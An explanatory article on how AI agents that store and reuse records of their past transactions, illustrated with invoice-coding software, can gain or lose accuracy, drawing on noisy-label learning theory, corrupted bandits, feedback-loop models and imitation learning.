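# Whether AI agents get better or worse by learning from their own past transactions

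## How an agent learns from its own history

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching a database, filling in a form or drafting a payment. A language model by itself retains nothing from one task to the next, so developers often add a store where the agent saves an account of each finished task and which it consults when a new task arrives. Each saved account, called a *record*, describes the task, what the agent did, and whatever anyone has learned about the result. An agent's *transaction history* is the collection of records from its own work.

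Developers hope that an agent with such a history will become more accurate as it works, as a new clerk does. But the history contains the agent's mistakes as well as its successes, and an agent that copies an old mistake and saves the result adds another bad example to its store. Whether learning from past transactions helps or harms therefore depends a good deal on how accurate the records are. It also depends on how the agent condenses them, who judges them, and whether the world has changed since they were made.

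Invoices make a convenient example. When a supplier bills a company, someone has to decide which account in the general ledger (the company's master list of financial accounts) to record the cost in, such as postage, marketing or legal fees. Bookkeepers call this coding the invoice, and several software firms now sell agents that do it by consulting the company's earlier invoices. Because the same suppliers send bills month after month, a relevant record nearly always exists. Recording a cost in the wrong account causes no immediate failure, so the error may not be found until the year-end audit, if ever.

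### From one invoice to the next

Suppose that Northgate, an imaginary courier firm, bills the company £240 for carrying display stands to a trade fair. The invoice is the task.

Next, the program retrieves stored records that resemble the new task and pastes them into the model's prompt as worked examples. A common method converts the text of every task into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and selects the records whose numbers are closest to those of the new task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents of this general type, one of which retrieves four past cases for every question it answers about hospital records. For the Northgate invoice, the search finds four earlier Northgate bills, all for ordinary parcels and all coded to postage.

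The model reads the new invoice alongside these four and proposes booking it as postage. This is a mistake under the company's accounting policy, which puts the cost of attending trade fairs in marketing.

The result of an action is whatever happens afterwards. Here, the £240 goes into the ledger under postage, and the marketing budget looks slightly healthier than it is. A *verdict* is a judgement that the action was right or wrong, which can come from an outcome, a person or another model. Some tasks supply a verdict by themselves, as when code runs or crashes. Invoice coding does not, so the verdict usually has to come from a reviewer. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes such an arrangement in the company's Business Central accounting software. The agent watches a mailbox, extracts the text of each invoice, identifies the supplier and drafts the coding, using the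 supplier's invoice history among other sources. A human supervisor can then confirm or change the draft. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* warns that the suggestions can be inaccurate and tells users to review every draft before approving it. Careful review also matters for learning, because an approval looks the same in the record whether the reviewer checked every delivery note or approved forty drafts in a minute.

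Last comes storage. The agent may save everything, or there may be a *filter*, which is any check that decides which records to keep for learning. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, write the unfiltered step compactly. Let $M_k$ be the memory before task number $k$. It holds a triple $(\tau_j, e_j, y_j)$ for every earlier task $j$: the task itself, the agent's execution of it, and the outcome. After task $k$ the agent adds one more:

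$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{(\tau_k, e_k, y_k)\}$$

The agent produced $e_k$ after reading records from $M_k$, so old records influence what new ones contain. If the reviewer passes the Northgate draft, the store will hold a trade-fair delivery filed under postage. The next time Northgate carries stands to a fair, this record will probably be the closest match. Researchers call it *error propagation* when a wrong record leads to a new wrong record and so affects later tasks.

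### Case memory, lesson memory and weight updates

The Northgate agent used *case memory*, which keeps past cases whole and shows them to the agent when a similar task arrives. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes such records as minimally processed, and therefore faithful enough for an agent to replay or imitate. Invoice software can do something similar by counting. According to Tungsten Automation's *Automatic coding suggestions*, the firm's AP Essentials program suggests whichever coding occurs most often among a supplier's last ten fully processed invoices, or the latest coding if all ten differ. Such a memory can change slowly. After ten identical wrong codings, an accountant who starts correcting every invoice must make five corrections before the right account appears as often as the wrong one, because each correction replaces only one old entry.

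Case memory is useful because it keeps the evidence. Each record includes the date, the supplier and the description of the goods, so a reviewer can later see what information the agent had and can delete a single bad record. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), another survey, notes that whole cases suit rare events because the agent doesn't have to decide immediately whether the event reflects a general rule. The drawback is that, as the store grows, cases that look alike but call for different decisions compete for retrieval, as happened with the parcels and the display stands.

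*Lesson memory* stores rules, summaries or skills that a model has written from past cases. In its announcement *Fix an invoice once and AP agent remembers forever*, the finance software company Ramp describes an agent that compares the raw scan of an invoice with the version the finance team approved, infers a rule from the difference and applies it to later bills. Accounting Today's *Ramp launches Stack for accounting firms* reports a similar design in another Ramp product, which after each task records the ledger accounts, source files and calculation methods that matter for that client.

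A rule such as "code Northgate to postage" condenses fifty records into one line and covers Northgate invoices unlike any in the store. But it omits the conditions behind those records. All fifty bills may have been for parcels, yet the rule doesn't mention parcels or exclude trade fairs. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, rules and skills often lose their links to the cases behind them, so correcting a case may leave the rule unchanged. Ramp says its agent cites the approved bills, instructions or supplier patterns behind every field it fills in, which would at least let a reviewer trace a bad rule to its source.

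A *weight update* changes the model itself by adjusting its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training. SAP's tutorial *Use the Invoice Object Recommendation (IOR) Business Blueprint* shows how to do this with invoices. The user starts a training job on a dataset of past invoices, waits for it to finish (about five minutes for the sample data, sometimes a few hours), then deploys the resulting model and sends it new invoices to code. The model no longer has to look up old cases, and it may have learned patterns that also hold for suppliers that weren't in the training data.

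But the trained model doesn't keep the invoices as separate records, so nobody can open it and find the one that led it to treat display stands as parcels. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, notes that memory held in parameters is harder to inspect and edit. Removing one bad example may mean correcting the dataset and training again, and further training can damage abilities the model already had, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Microsoft says it does not train AI models on its customers' data, so anything the Payables Agent learns from a company's invoices must come from the stored history rather than from new weights.

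### Four faults in a record

The Northgate record is an example of *a wrong action stored as right*. The agent coded a trade-fair delivery to postage, the draft went through, and the store now returns it as a precedent. Wang and colleagues observe that stored executions record what happened but don't guarantee that it was correct. Retrieval doesn't protect against such errors either, because it ranks records by their resemblance to the new task, and a wrong record can resemble it as closely as a right one.

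*A wrong verdict* does damage even when the agent has acted well. Suppose the company pays in December for a year's software licence, and the agent correctly books most of the cost as a prepayment to be spread over the following months. A hurried reviewer then moves the whole amount to December's software expenses. The record now marks the right action as an error and the wrong one as its correction, and an agent with lesson memory may then write a rule against prepayments. The two faults can overlap, since whoever approved the Northgate draft without checking it properly also gave a wrong verdict. Machine-learning researchers would call both *label noise*, meaning errors in the recorded answers a system learns from. The distinction still matters because more review helps with mistakes that nobody looked at, but makes things worse when the reviewers have misunderstood the policy.

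With *a missing result*, the record doesn't show whether the agent's decision was right. Suppose the agent codes a consultant's bill to legal fees, nobody reviews it, and the auditors will not look at that account until spring. The system's designer has to decide whether to keep the record as a precedent. Discarding it may lose a good example, but keeping it treats an unreviewed decision as if it had been approved. Tungsten Automation's program counts every invoice that has gone all the way through the system, including any submitted without coding lines. If most of a supplier's recent invoices have no coding lines, the program may suggest leaving the next one uncoded too.

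A correct record can also go out of date. Until March the company used its web-hosting service only for office systems, and coded the bills to office IT. In April it began to sell software online from the same servers and moved the bills to cost of sales. The records from before April are all accurate, but an agent that follows them will code bills for current hosting to the wrong account. A change in the world that makes correct records misleading is called *drift*. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes drift from error, and recommends correcting false records but keeping accurate, expired ones in the store with a note that they no longer hold. The expired records can still be useful, because a late bill for February's hosting that arrives in May belongs in the old account.

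Ramp says its agent notices when a finance team switches from paying a supplier after twenty days to paying on receipt, and then follows the new practice. To do that reliably, an agent has to distinguish a policy change from a run of mistakes, and the two can look the same from the records alone.

### What a rising score leaves open

If the agent codes 80 per cent of invoices correctly in January and 90 per cent in June, it may have learned from its history, but other changes could also explain the improvement. The invoices may have been easier in June, when most were utility bills, than in January, when many came from new suppliers. The vendor may have switched to a better language model in April; *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that learn across tasks, notes that a stronger model may do better without having learned anything along the way. Or, if the score counts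 drafts that reviewers left unchanged, the reviewers may have become careless. Ramp says it now processes twice as many invoices without manual work, but this is based on its own count of bills that needed no later correction, which could have risen for any of these reasons.

The most useful check is a *reset baseline*: the same agent does the same tasks, with its memory wiped before each one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* defines the contribution of accumulated experience at time $t$ as the difference between the two scores:

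$$\Delta P_t = P_{\text{stateful}}(t) - P_{\text{reset}}(t)$$

Suppose an agent that keeps its history scores 80 per cent on invoices in January and 90 per cent in June, while the same agent with its history wiped scores 80 per cent and then 89 per cent. The history then accounts for one point of the ten-point gain, and the other nine come from easier invoices or a better model.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, also ask how much of the possible gain an agent achieved. In their test, which uses visual puzzles, the agent pays for every wrong answer and for every worked example it requests, and it pays the full budget if it fails, so a lower cost is better. Let $U_0$ be the average cost for the wiped agent, $U$ the cost for the agent that keeps its history, and $U^*$ the cost with a perfect memory, which pays only on the first meeting with each kind of puzzle. The share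 learned is then

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}$$

An agent that keeps nothing scores 0, one with perfect memory scores 1, and a negative score means the history made the agent worse. The formula doesn't depend on how the agent carries information forward, so memories and weight updates can be compared on the same scale. For weight updates, wiping means restoring the original parameters.

An agent with a *fixed memory* starts with a set of records, consults them on every task and never adds to them. Xiong and colleagues build this set from cases with known correct answers, then compare the agent with others that start from the same set and save their own work. This comparison tests only the effect of adding records. An agent that stores everything can do worse than one that stores nothing new.

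To test whether mistakes in the records are to blame, the same researchers use a version with *error-free records*. The agent retrieves the same cases as before, but the researchers replace the stored action in each with the true answer. In the invoice example, the search would return the same Northgate bills with an auditor's coding in place of the agent's. Because the cases are the same, a gap between the two versions points to the errors in them. Few companies could run this comparison on their own books, because it requires the true answer to every past case. Using error-free records also doesn't remove drift, since a record that was right when the agent wrote it stays in the set.

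None of these scores show whether the agent used a particular record. If the courier had printed "marketing department, trade fair" on the invoice, for example, the agent could get the account right whatever it retrieved. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, therefore compare each retrieved memory with what the agent could already see, then check the agent's later actions for signs that the memory influenced them. An agent may succeed despite a harmful memory, or fail even though a helpful one guided some of its steps.

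A single run can also mislead, because language models choose their words partly at random and an early chance error becomes a record that affects later tasks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, therefore repeat each experiment three times. They also shuffle the tasks, because the standard order in some widely used tests puts easy tasks first. That order, which real tasks such as processing suppliers' invoices don't follow, lets an agent collect good records before it meets anything hard.

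The two sides of a comparison must also differ only in their memory, which is hard to arrange. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) lists mistakes in its own experiments. One memory filled up with records that the program never read. A repeat run of the same questions could retrieve its own earlier answers. In another case, the experimenters had fixed the code that extracts the model's answer on only one side of the comparison, and memory appeared to bring a gain of 37 percentage points. With the same code on both sides, the gain was one point.

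## What theory says about learning from inaccurate records

Learning theorists have studied faulty training data since the 1980s, usually in a simpler setting than an agent with a memory. In that setting, the errors come from an outside source, such as a careless clerk or a dishonest supplier, rather than from the learner. Even then, the harm depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. A learner can overcome a 30 per cent error rate if the errors are random, but can go wrong at 6 per cent if they all concern the same supplier.

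### Regret when the answers are right

Working through a stream of tasks resembles what theorists call *online learning*. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) describes it as a series of rounds in which the learner receives a question, gives an answer, sees the true answer and suffers a loss. For invoice coding, the loss could be 1 for a wrong account and 0 for the right one. Online learning has no separate training period. In the foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi contrasts it with the statistical approach, which trains a model on one set of data and tests it on another.

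*Regret* is how much worse the learner has done in total than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Let $H$ be a set of candidate rules, such as all the coding policies a company might have. For invoice $t$, let $x_t$ be the invoice, $p_t$ the learner's answer, $y_t$ the true answer and $\ell$ the loss. After $T$ invoices,

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_t, y_t) - \min_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(h(x_t), y_t)$$

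If the learner miscodes 60 of 1,000 invoices and the best single policy would have miscoded 20, the learner's regret is 40, or 0.04 per invoice. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) treats a guarantee as trivial if it lets regret grow in proportion to the number of tasks, $T$, since a learner that never improves can meet it. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per task shrinks towards zero, which is the sign that the algorithm has learned from its mistakes.

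A method called Halving shows why accurate feedback has this effect. Suppose there are two accounts to choose from and 1,024 candidate policies, one of which is always right. For each invoice, the learner picks the account that most of the remaining policies give. It is then shown the correct account and deletes every policy that gave a different one. Each mistake deletes at least half of the remaining policies, because at least half gave the same wrong answer. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 policies to one, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however many invoices arrive. A learner that followed any surviving policy, instead of the majority, could make 1,023 mistakes.

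Usually no policy is perfect. For that case, Shalev-Shwartz gives a method that chooses its answers partly at random and keeps expected regret below $\sqrt{0.5 \ln|H| \cdot T}$. With 1,024 policies, the limit is about 19 after 100 invoices and 186 after 10,000, so the limit per invoice falls from 0.19 to 0.019. The method needs randomness because an opponent who could predict every answer could make every answer wrong. The learner only approaches the accuracy of the best policy in $H$, and that policy may itself be inaccurate.

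Halving depends on every answer being true. One false answer can delete the right policy, and the method cannot restore it.

### Random errors

A learner can tolerate false answers if it counts how many examples each rule disagrees with, instead of deleting a rule at its first disagreement. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) analysed this approach for random label noise. In its model, each example is genuine, but its yes-or-no label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the other labels, where $\eta$ is less than one half.

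Take a rule that gives the wrong answer on a fraction $d$ of cases. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

For the correct rule, $d$ is zero, so it disagrees with the labels at rate $\eta$, and every other rule disagrees more often. Noise narrows the gap between good and bad rules without reversing their order. With clean labels, a rule that is wrong on 10 per cent of invoices disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with none. At 30 per cent noise, the two rates are 34 and 30 per cent, and at 45 per cent noise they are 46 and 45 per cent.

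Chance variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. To detect a gap half as wide, a learner therefore needs four times as many. Since noise multiplies the gap by $1-2\eta$, the number of examples grows as

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

This comes to about 1.6 times as many examples at 10 per cent noise, 6.25 times at 30 per cent and 100 times at 45 per cent. A task that requires 200 clean records would require roughly 310, 1,250 or 20,000 records at those noise rates. At 50 per cent the labels carry no information. Angluin and Laird also showed that the learner needn't know the noise rate beforehand, because it can estimate the rate from how often the best-fitting candidate rule disagrees with the labels.

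These figures assume that the learner pools its records. An agent that finds the closest match and copies it gets no such benefit: if 30 per cent of records are wrong, independently of one another, the copied answer is wrong 30 per cent of the time, whether the store holds a hundred records or a million. Suppose instead that the agent retrieves eleven equally relevant records and takes the majority answer. It then errs only if six or more of the eleven are wrong:

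$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} (0.3)^k (0.7)^{11-k} \approx 0.078$$

Pooling eleven records cuts the error rate from 30 per cent to about 8, and pooling twenty-one cuts it to under 3. Pooling helps much less when the records are barely more accurate than chance.

| Share of records wrong | Examples needed, compared with clean records | Error when copying one record | Error when taking the majority of eleven |
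|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 10% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 30% | 8% |
| 45% | 100 times | 45% | 37% |

The calculation includes only two possible accounts, so all the wrong records have the same account. With a dozen accounts, random errors would be spread across different wrong accounts, and the right account would win more often. Tungsten Automation's program pools a supplier's last ten invoices in roughly this way.

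### Systematic errors

Random errors tend to cancel because they have no common cause. When errors do share a cause, consulting more records can make an agent more likely to be wrong. Suppose the person who approves Northgate's bills often mistakes trade-fair deliveries for ordinary parcels, so 60 per cent of the records of such deliveries carry the postage code. An agent that copies one of these records is wrong 60 per cent of the time. An agent that follows the majority of 11 records is wrong about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 records this rises to about 98 per cent.

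The overall error rate in the records may understate how often the agent will make mistakes. If trade-fair deliveries make up a tenth of the company's invoices and every other record is correct, only 6 per cent of the records are wrong. But an agent that has pooled enough trade-fair records will miscode nearly all such deliveries, or about 10 per cent of its invoices.

Angluin and Laird give an example in which a wrong rule fits the labels better than the right one. The correct answer is yes for both kinds of case in the example. The rare kind makes up 10 per cent of cases and has the wrong label 60 per cent of the time. The common kind makes up the other 90 per cent and has the wrong label 48 per cent of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2 per cent of all labels, while a rule that answers no for the rare kind and yes for the common kind disagrees with only 47.2 per cent. A learner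 that chooses the rule with the best fit will therefore choose the wrong one, even though fewer than half of the labels are false, and more data will only make that choice more certain.

Low regret does not guarantee that an agent behaves correctly, because regret is calculated from the answers the agent receives, even if they are wrong. If a reviewer misunderstands the company's policy on trade-fair deliveries, an agent can match the reviewer almost perfectly and still break the policy on every such delivery. A thousand more records from the same reviewer could not expose the problem, but an auditor could expose it by independently checking twenty.

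### Malicious errors

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the worst case. With probability $\eta$, each example the learner receives can be anything at all, including whatever would mislead it most. The name suggests fraud, but Kearns and Li also had in mind faulty equipment, which can mangle data in ways that nobody would think to model. They proved that, for almost any set of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ unless

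$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

No algorithm can reach 90 per cent accuracy if about 9 per cent or more of its examples are bad, no matter how many examples it gets or how long it runs.

The proof constructs two situations in which the right answers differ but the learner receives the same data. For example, suppose that 90 of 100 invoice records are honest and an opponent has written the other 10. Trade-fair deliveries make up one ninth of genuine invoices, so 10 of the honest records show such a delivery correctly coded to marketing. The opponent's 10 records show identical deliveries coded to postage. If postage were the correct account, the opponent could code its 10 records to marketing instead and produce exactly the same 100 records. The learner cannot tell which situation it is in, so whichever account it picks, it will be wrong in one of them on a ninth of all genuine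 invoices, or 11 per cent. When the opponent writes a share $\eta$ of the records, this minimum error rate is $\eta/(1-\eta)$.

Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a learner allowed to answer at random can lower the floor to half that figure, using a practical number of examples. In the invoice example, a learner that tosses a coin for each trade-fair delivery is wrong on about 5.6 per cent of all invoices in either situation. Blanc also showed that a learner that gives definite answers does worse only when a single case makes up a large share of the data. This may well be true of bookkeeping, where the same suppliers send almost the same bill every month.

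Malicious noise limits accuracy far more than random noise does. At 30 per cent random noise, a learner with enough examples can reach any desired level of accuracy short of perfection. At 30 per cent malicious noise, its guaranteed error cannot fall below 43 per cent for definite answers or 21 per cent for randomised ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, also consider "nasty" noise, where an opponent reads the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. The minimum error for definite answers is then $2\eta$. They point out that contradictory examples can be informative, because if the same case appears with both labels, at least one label must be false. For some problems, a fast algorithm that uses this clue tolerates more malicious noise than any fast algorithm that lets the two examples cancel out.

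Learners that see both positive examples (cases that belong to a category) and negative ones can tolerate random noise rates close to one half. Kearns and Li also proved that with positive examples alone, even random noise has to stay below $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the same limit as for malicious noise. In invoice coding, a pairing of an invoice with an account can be treated as a positive example if the coding is right. A filter that keeps only approved codings then leaves the agent with positive examples, some of them false, and no rejected ones. The analogy isn't exact, but it suggests that discarding known failures hurts learning when approvals are unreliable.

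### Corrupted results when the agent sees only its own choice

In all these results the learner sees a label for every case, though the label may be wrong. Many agents get only *selective feedback*, meaning they learn the result of the action they took but not of the alternatives. Suppose an agent can chase suppliers for missing order numbers by email, telephone or web form. If it sends an email, it finds out whether the email worked, but not whether a call would have worked better. Theorists call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine known as a "one-armed bandit". In the basic version, each of $K$ actions has a fixed average reward, which the learner can discover only by trying that action. Regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the best action.

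Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, let an adversary alter some of the rewards before the learner sees them. They measure the damage by adding up the largest alteration in each round. If $r_S^t(a)$ is the true reward of action $a$ in round $t$, and $r^t(a)$ the reward after tampering, the total corruption is at most $C$ when

$$\sum_t \max_a \left| r^t(a) - r_S^t(a) \right| \leq C$$

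Turning one success into a failure uses up 1 unit of $C$.

A little early corruption can ruin a standard algorithm. One common method tries every action in turn and permanently drops any that performs clearly worse than the others. If someone logs the first few successful phone calls as failures, the method may drop the telephone even though it is the best option. Since the agent never calls again, it gathers no evidence to correct the mistake, and its regret grows with every later task. To fix this, Lykouris and colleagues run several versions of the method side by side. The slower versions handle only a small random share of the tasks, so they receive only a small share of the corruption, and they can override the faster ones.

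In their guarantee, corruption multiplies the ordinary regret by a factor of roughly $KC$. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, made it a separate cost:

$$O(KC) + \tilde{O}\left(\sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i}\right)$$

Here $i^*$ is the best action, and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the average rewards of $i^*$ and action $i$. The notation omits constants and, in the second term, logarithms. The algorithm works in periods of increasing length, and in each one it chooses actions using only the results from the previous period. It also occasionally tries actions that look poor, so it can reassess any that early corruption made look bad.

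The regret bound for Zimmert and Seldin's *Tsallis-INF* (2018) has a corruption term that grows only with the square root of $C$. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) reduced its logarithmic factors. But these bounds are on regret in the altered rewards, and converting them to true rewards can add up to $2C$.

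Later work covers actions that the learner describes by $d$ numerical features, such as the size of a supplier or the age of a debt. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, let the adversary decide whether to falsify a result after seeing the learner's action. The adversary does most damage by falsifying the results of actions the learner seldom takes, because each of those results strongly affects the learner's estimates. Di and Gu achieve regret of about $d\sqrt{T} + dC$, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors, so some regret proportional to $C$ is unavoidable. Their algorithm needs the value of $C$ in advance. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, give a method for a related problem that can work without that value.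 It limits how far any one surprising reward can shift its estimates.

Whether experience eventually outweighs the corruption depends on whether the corruption stops. With three ways of contacting suppliers and 50 falsified results, $KC$ is 150. Ignoring constants, that is 0.15 per task over 1,000 tasks and 0.0015 per task over 100,000. If 5 per cent of results are false indefinitely, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound stays at 0.15 per task. Random errors can be much less harmful, because the best action may still look best.

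### Where agents depart from the assumptions

Angluin and Laird's guarantee applies to a learner that compares every candidate rule with all of its examples and picks the one with the fewest disagreements. They proved that this search is NP-complete even for some very simple kinds of rule, so no known method is fast in every case. A language model reading four retrieved invoices doesn't do this search. It may follow the majority or whichever record looks most like the new bill. Updating the model's weights is closer to what the theory describes, because training usually adjusts the model to fit the whole dataset.

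Retrieval also makes the assumption of independent errors false. The records closest to a new invoice probably share its supplier, and often a reviewer. If one reviewer decided how to code all eleven retrieved records, and had a 30 per cent chance of misunderstanding the policy, the majority is wrong 30 per cent of the time, rather than the 8 per cent expected with independent errors, because all eleven records reflect a single judgment.

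The guarantees also require feedback in every round. Shalev-Shwartz's learner always sees the true answer, and the bandit learner always sees a reward, even if someone has altered it. An agent gets neither when nobody reviews its invoices, and if it stores its own answers as the true ones, it will record no mistakes. The basic regret guarantees also compare the learner with one fixed rule, which is a poor standard once the correct coding has changed.

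The corrupted-bandit guarantees are useful only if $C$ is small compared with the number of tasks. An agent that saves its own mistakes as precedents may increase $C$ as it works.

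## When the agent writes the records it learns from

The errors an agent adds to its own transaction history can build up from one round of work to the next.

### A small model of the loop

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of a real system. Suppose that a share $m$ of an agent's stored records are wrong. For each new task, the agent follows a stored record with probability $f$. If that record is wrong, the new answer is wrong too. If the record is right, the agent still spoils it with probability $d$ when adapting it to the new task, as the Northgate agent did when it applied a correct parcel coding to display stands. With probability $1-f$, the agent ignores its records and works out the answer alone, with an error rate of $b$. Its overall error rate on new tasks is

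$$p = f\,[m + (1-m)d] + (1-f)\,b$$

Let $f$ be 0.8, $d$ be 0.05 and $b$ be 0.1. Without stored records, the agent would miscode 10 per cent of invoices. With a store of entirely correct records, it would miscode 6 per cent.

Suppose the agent's unfiltered output from each round becomes its memory for the next. After the first round, 6 per cent of the records are wrong, and the error rate rises to 10.6 per cent in the second round. It reaches 14.0 per cent in the third and eventually settles at 25 per cent, two and a half times the rate of an agent with no memory.

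The share of wrong records stops at 25 per cent because the agent also corrects some errors by accident. A new record based on a right one comes out wrong 6 per cent of the time. A new record based on a wrong one comes out right 18 per cent of the time, when the agent happens to ignore the record (probability 0.2) and then gets the answer right (0.9). Once a quarter of the records are wrong, the agent introduces and corrects errors at the same rate. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a memory with a fixed number of slots. If a right slot turns wrong with probability at most $\gamma$ at each update, and a wrong slot turns right with probability at least $\lambda$, the long-run share of wrong slots is at most $\gamma/(\gamma+\lambda)$. With $\gamma = 0.06$ and $\lambda = 0.18$, this bound is also 25 per cent.

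Following the records more often makes the agent better at first but worse later. If $f$ rises to 0.9, the error rate with clean records falls to 5.5 per cent, but the long-run rate rises to 38 per cent. If the agent never corrupted a correct record ($d=0$), the error rate in the unfiltered loop would settle at exactly 10 per cent, so even then memory would give no lasting improvement.

Most agents add to their store instead of replacing it, which slows the decline but doesn't change the error rate they eventually reach. Starting from 100 correct records, the same agent would have an error rate of about 14 per cent once its store held 1,000 records, and about 19 per cent at 10,000. Researchers who study model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on model-generated data, also compare adding data with replacing it.

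### What a filter has to achieve

Let $r$ be the chance that a filter keeps a wrong record, divided by the chance that it keeps a right one. If a share $p$ of new records are wrong, the share of wrong records that reach the store is

$$m = \frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}$$

The agent does better in the long run than it would alone only if $p$ settles below $b$. Combining the two equations turns this into a condition on the filter:

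$$r < 1 - \frac{d}{b}$$

With the numbers above, the limit is one half. The filter must keep wrong records less than half as often as right ones.

| Chance of keeping a wrong record, relative to a right one | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 25% |
| 0.8 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0 | 6% |

With a filter that keeps every right record and one wrong record in five, the agent's error rate is therefore about 7 per cent. With a reviewer who passes 95 per cent of right drafts and 60 per cent of wrong ones, it is about 12 per cent, which is worse than with no memory. Discarding more records doesn't help unless the filter discards wrong ones at a higher rate than right ones. And if the agent errs as often when working from right records as it does without memory, no filter can make memory reduce its errors. How well people and models distinguish right actions from wrong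 ones in practice has to be measured.

Some systems score a record by whether the agent succeeded on the tasks for which it retrieved that record. Yang and colleagues call a weakness of this method the memory-reward trap. Suppose the agent retrieves three useful invoices and one irrelevant one, and codes the new bill correctly. All four invoices get credit. If the irrelevant invoice usually turns up alongside useful ones, its score stays high however many tasks the agent completes, because more tasks only give a more precise estimate of the group's success. The agent would have to try similar tasks with and without a record to find out what that record contributes.

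### When early errors decide the outcome

The model simplifies by assuming that every task is equally likely to go wrong, although bookkeeping errors tend to cluster around particular suppliers and reviewers. It also assumes that the agent is as likely to follow a record when other records contradict it as when they all agree.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured what happens when that willingness varies. In each run, a language model answered the same question about an invented company 150 times. The true answer was a number, and the false answer differed from it by one digit. The model's store began with about ten records, nine of them false. Each time, the model read eight records drawn at random from the store, and its answer became a new record.

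Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with mostly false records and 39 with mostly true ones. Only 8 ended with between 31 and 51 per cent false. The more false records a model retrieved, the more likely it was to write another, so an early majority of either kind tended to grow. In two runs of the same model, seven of the first eight records retrieved were false. One run happened to begin with a true answer and ended with 7 per cent false records, while the other began with a false answer and ended with 99 per cent. Few individual agents may therefore have an error rate close to an average such as the 25 per cent above.

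A larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the same problem and ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store. Prior knowledge helped somewhat. When Chen and colleagues used real facts, such as capital cities, and all eight retrieved records were false, models repeated the falsehood 71 per cent of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41 per cent for those they had learned best. A company's private coding policy is presumably closer to the facts learned least well.

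Correct records helped most when they arrived early. With 15 correct records added over the 150 steps, 20 per cent of runs ended mostly false if those records came first, 33 per cent if they came at even intervals and 40 per cent if they came last, compared with 47 per cent without them. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, but the ranking held in a larger repeat. A filter that admitted only answers agreeing with the majority of the store made matters worse when most of the store was false, because it rejected the corrections. The results also depend on how the agent retrieves records. Choosing them by similarity instead of at random changed the share of mostly false runs by 50 percentage points in one condition.

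Deleting a faulty rule from lesson memory may not remove it permanently. Wang and colleagues note that the records the agent made while following the rule remain in the store, and the agent can infer the same rule from them again.

### Mistakes within one long task

Errors can also build up within a single task, even when every training record is correct. *Imitation learning* trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose an agent has learned from an accountant's records to reconcile a supplier's account in 20 steps, and makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time in the situations the accountant met. At step three, it opens the wrong supplier's account. The accountant never did this, so the records don't show how to notice the mistake and go back, and every later step may also go wrong.

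Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the learner's extra loss can grow with the square of the task's length. If $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters and $T$ is the number of steps, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as about $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1%, an agent that never recovers from its first mistake would make about 2 mistakes on average in 20 steps and about 7 in 40, while one that always recovers immediately would average 0.2 and 0.4.

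More expert records may not fix this. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart around a floating racetrack by copying a human player. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to get back from the edge. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the program often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

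Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), starts by training the learner on the expert's records. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labelled situations join the original data, the learner retrains on everything, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

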